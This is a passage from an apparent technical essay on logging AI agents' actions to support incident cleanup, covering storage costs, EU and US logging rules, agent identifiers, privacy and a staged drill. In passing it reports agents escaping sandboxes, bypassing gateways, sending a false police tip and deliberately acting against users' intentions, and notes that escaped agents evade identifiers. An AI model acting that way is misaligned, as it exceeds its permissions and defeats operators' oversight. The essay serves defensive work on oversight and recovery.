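Suppose an operator starts 10,000 agent runs a day and each makes 200 tool calls, for a total of two million calls a day. Assume an action record takes 2 kilobytes, a full reply averages 30 kilobytes, and 5% of calls change something whose prior state takes 50 kilobytes.

| | Per day | Kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Action records | 4 GB | 1.5 TB |
| Prior states | 5 GB | 1.8 TB |
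| Full replies | 60 GB | 21.9 TB |
| **Total** | **69 GB** | **25.2 TB** |

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing everything logged in a year would cost about $500 a month. Two years of action records and prior states, without the replies, would take 6.6 terabytes and cost about $130 a month. Cleanup depends mostly on the action records and prior states, so an operator short of money should delete the replies first.

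The weakest assumption is that prior states are small enough to store in the log. If an agent deletes a 500-gigabyte database, saving its prior state would take more space than logging a week of the agent's other actions. For large objects, the record should instead contain a pointer to an existing backup that the agent can't delete.

Searching logs can cost far more than storing them. If having a model read one transcript cost ten cents, reading the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged would cost $920,000, and reading all 481 million would cost about $48 million. A destination field in every record would let an operator list all the runs that contacted unapproved addresses without paying a model to read transcripts.

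### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act has the most prominent logging rules for AI. Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*).

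None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

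These rules would do little for the cleanups described here. They cover only high-risk systems, which usually excludes a coding agent or a model under test. Article 12 describes what the logs are for, mainly spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and it doesn't mention prior state. Keeping logs for six months would also have been too short for the January incident. The amendment could help sooner in an investigation by letting the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain any data and documents they haven't already deleted.

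*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum known as M-26-14, set new logging rules for US federal agencies. It replaced a 2021 memorandum that required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to Splunk's *M-26-14*. Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), calls some of the old requirements "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) supports this, reporting that 20 of 23 agencies missed the old deadline, partly because of staff shortages and technical obstacles.

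Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must make it possible to identify who performed an operation, which items they accessed, changed or destroyed, any changes in privileges, and how much data an incident affected. Timestamps must be consistently accurate. These requirements are much closer to what cleanup needs, and they cover systems that contractors run for an agency. They also matter for AI agents because some of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October involved federal websites.

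The memorandum still doesn't require logs to record the value an item had before a change. It requires regular hashing of logs only at the third of its four maturity levels. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days of the release of CISA's guide. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates the guide to 20 August, so the deadline is 6 July 2027. The memorandum's retention rules are also inconsistent, because the third level requires only three months of searchable logs while the baseline requires six. The memorandum doesn't apply to AI companies' own research systems, where most of the 2026 incidents began.

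OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines common names for fields in AI agent records, such as the agent, conversation, tool and individual tool call. This makes it easier to combine records from several vendors. The versions published through 2025 made the inputs and results of tool calls optional because they might contain sensitive data, and had no standard field for the state before a call. Operators can add one. They also need to send records off the agent's machine earlier, because OpenTelemetry normally exports the record of an operation after the operation ends, and the record can be lost if the machine crashes before then.

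NIST Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, calls for audit records that show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the people or objects involved. Other controls cover protection of the records, including with cryptography. Again, none of these controls calls for recording the prior state. In August 2025, NIST began adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

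The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and establish ongoing visibility. The guidance is voluntary and meant for organisations adopting agents, so it puts no duty on a service that someone else's agent reaches.

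An operator that followed all of these would have good records of who did what and when, but might still be unable to restore any of the old prices.

### Agent identifiers

Researchers proposed better records well before the 2026 incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) suggested agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier accompanies an agent's requests to a service so the service can recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one and who is responsible for it.

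An identifier might have helped with the false police tip. The police website could have rejected the form or marked the tip as coming from an agent, and staff would have known whom to contact. But they would still have had to notice the message, which had gone to spam.

Identifiers would be less useful for tracing an agent that has broken out of its sandbox, because the operator's gateway would normally attach them and an escaped agent no longer uses the gateway. Anyone could also copy an identifier to make another company look responsible. A digital signature prevents copying, and RFC 9421, an internet standard, describes how to sign web requests. But a service can't assume that an unsigned request came from a human, because most software doesn't sign its requests.

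An assistant that sends the same identifier everywhere also creates a privacy risk, because websites can use it to track the person the assistant works for. Using a different random identifier for each run avoids most of this tracking. The operator keeps the list that connects identifiers to runs and consults it when a service reports a problem.

### Logs for finding causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a framework for investigating agents' mistakes. They divide the causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions on a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

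METR made a similar proposal in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers read complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models involved. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

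Cleanup can't wait that long, and responders have an easier question to answer. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave language models the logs of failed tasks in which several agents had worked together. The best method named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but identified the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but the test shows that finding a cause can be hard even with the logs, because it requires judging which of many actions mattered. To reverse an agent's changes, responders need a complete list of them, which they can get from a database query if the logs have the right fields.

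The two purposes also require different retention periods. A model's written reasoning can help explain why it acted, but it rarely helps anyone restore a setting. An operator could reasonably delete the reasoning from uneventful runs long before deleting the action records.

### Privacy and confidentiality

A log that is more useful for cleanup can also do more damage if it leaks, because the prior states it records contain customers' data and the replies contain whatever the agent saw. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the replies included several hundred rows from a real company's database. Data protection law, such as the GDPR, generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, so an operator has to justify storing such material for a year in case something went wrong.

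The action record can contain a fingerprint of the prior state, with the state itself stored separately and encrypted with its own key. When the operator no longer needs the contents, or a person successfully requests their deletion, the operator destroys the key. The hash chain remains valid because it covers only the fingerprint. Destroying the key also prevents responders from restoring the old value, so the operator should first check that nobody is investigating the run.

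At M-26-14's highest maturity level, staff get access to logs only when they need it, and retiring old logs takes two approvals. Operators could apply both rules to agent logs, especially to the encrypted secrets.

Confidentiality can also stop an operator from sharing evidence with the people who need it. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. If each record has an owner field, an operator can give each organisation only the records about its own systems. The operator may still want to hide its own prompts and tools, but the organisation can do most of its cleanup without them if it has the requests, results, times and prior states.

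### A drill

An operator can stage a small incident to find out whether its logs are good enough. This drill tests the whole cleanup, while CISA's guide includes checklists for testing whether logs are usable, timely and detailed enough.

1. One person, working on a copy of the real systems, performs 24 actions through an ordinary agent account and keeps a sealed list of them. They should include creating an account, reading a key without using it, changing a price, deleting a file, starting a subagent at a vendor, and making a request that bypasses the gateway. A few should fail.
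2. Other staff make some legitimate changes afterwards, including one to the same price.
3. The same person then attacks a copy of the log by editing one record, deleting another and removing the last five. They also switch off logging for ten minutes.
4. The response team gets the logs but not the transcript. It has to list the agent's actions, name the credentials to revoke, restore the data, draft a notice to one owner, and report any sign of tampering.
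5. Someone compares the results with the sealed list, and checks that the repaired systems still have the legitimate changes.

If the team finds 22 of the 24 actions and both missing ones came from the vendor's subagent, the operator should find out whether the vendor failed to record the parent run or never sent its logs. If the team finds ten changes but can restore only seven, the other three records probably lack a usable prior state. Time also matters, because if a team needs four days to identify a stolen key, whoever holds it has four more days of access.

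The team should also retrieve a known record that is at least eight months old, the upper end of the delay in Anthropic's January case. An archive can fail without anyone noticing until they try to read it, for instance because someone has lost the encryption key or the software no longer reads the old format.

One successful drill can still miss a problem. If the logs omit 5% of actions at random, all 24 actions would still appear about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). The operator should repeat the drill with different actions, and run it again after adding a vendor or a tool.
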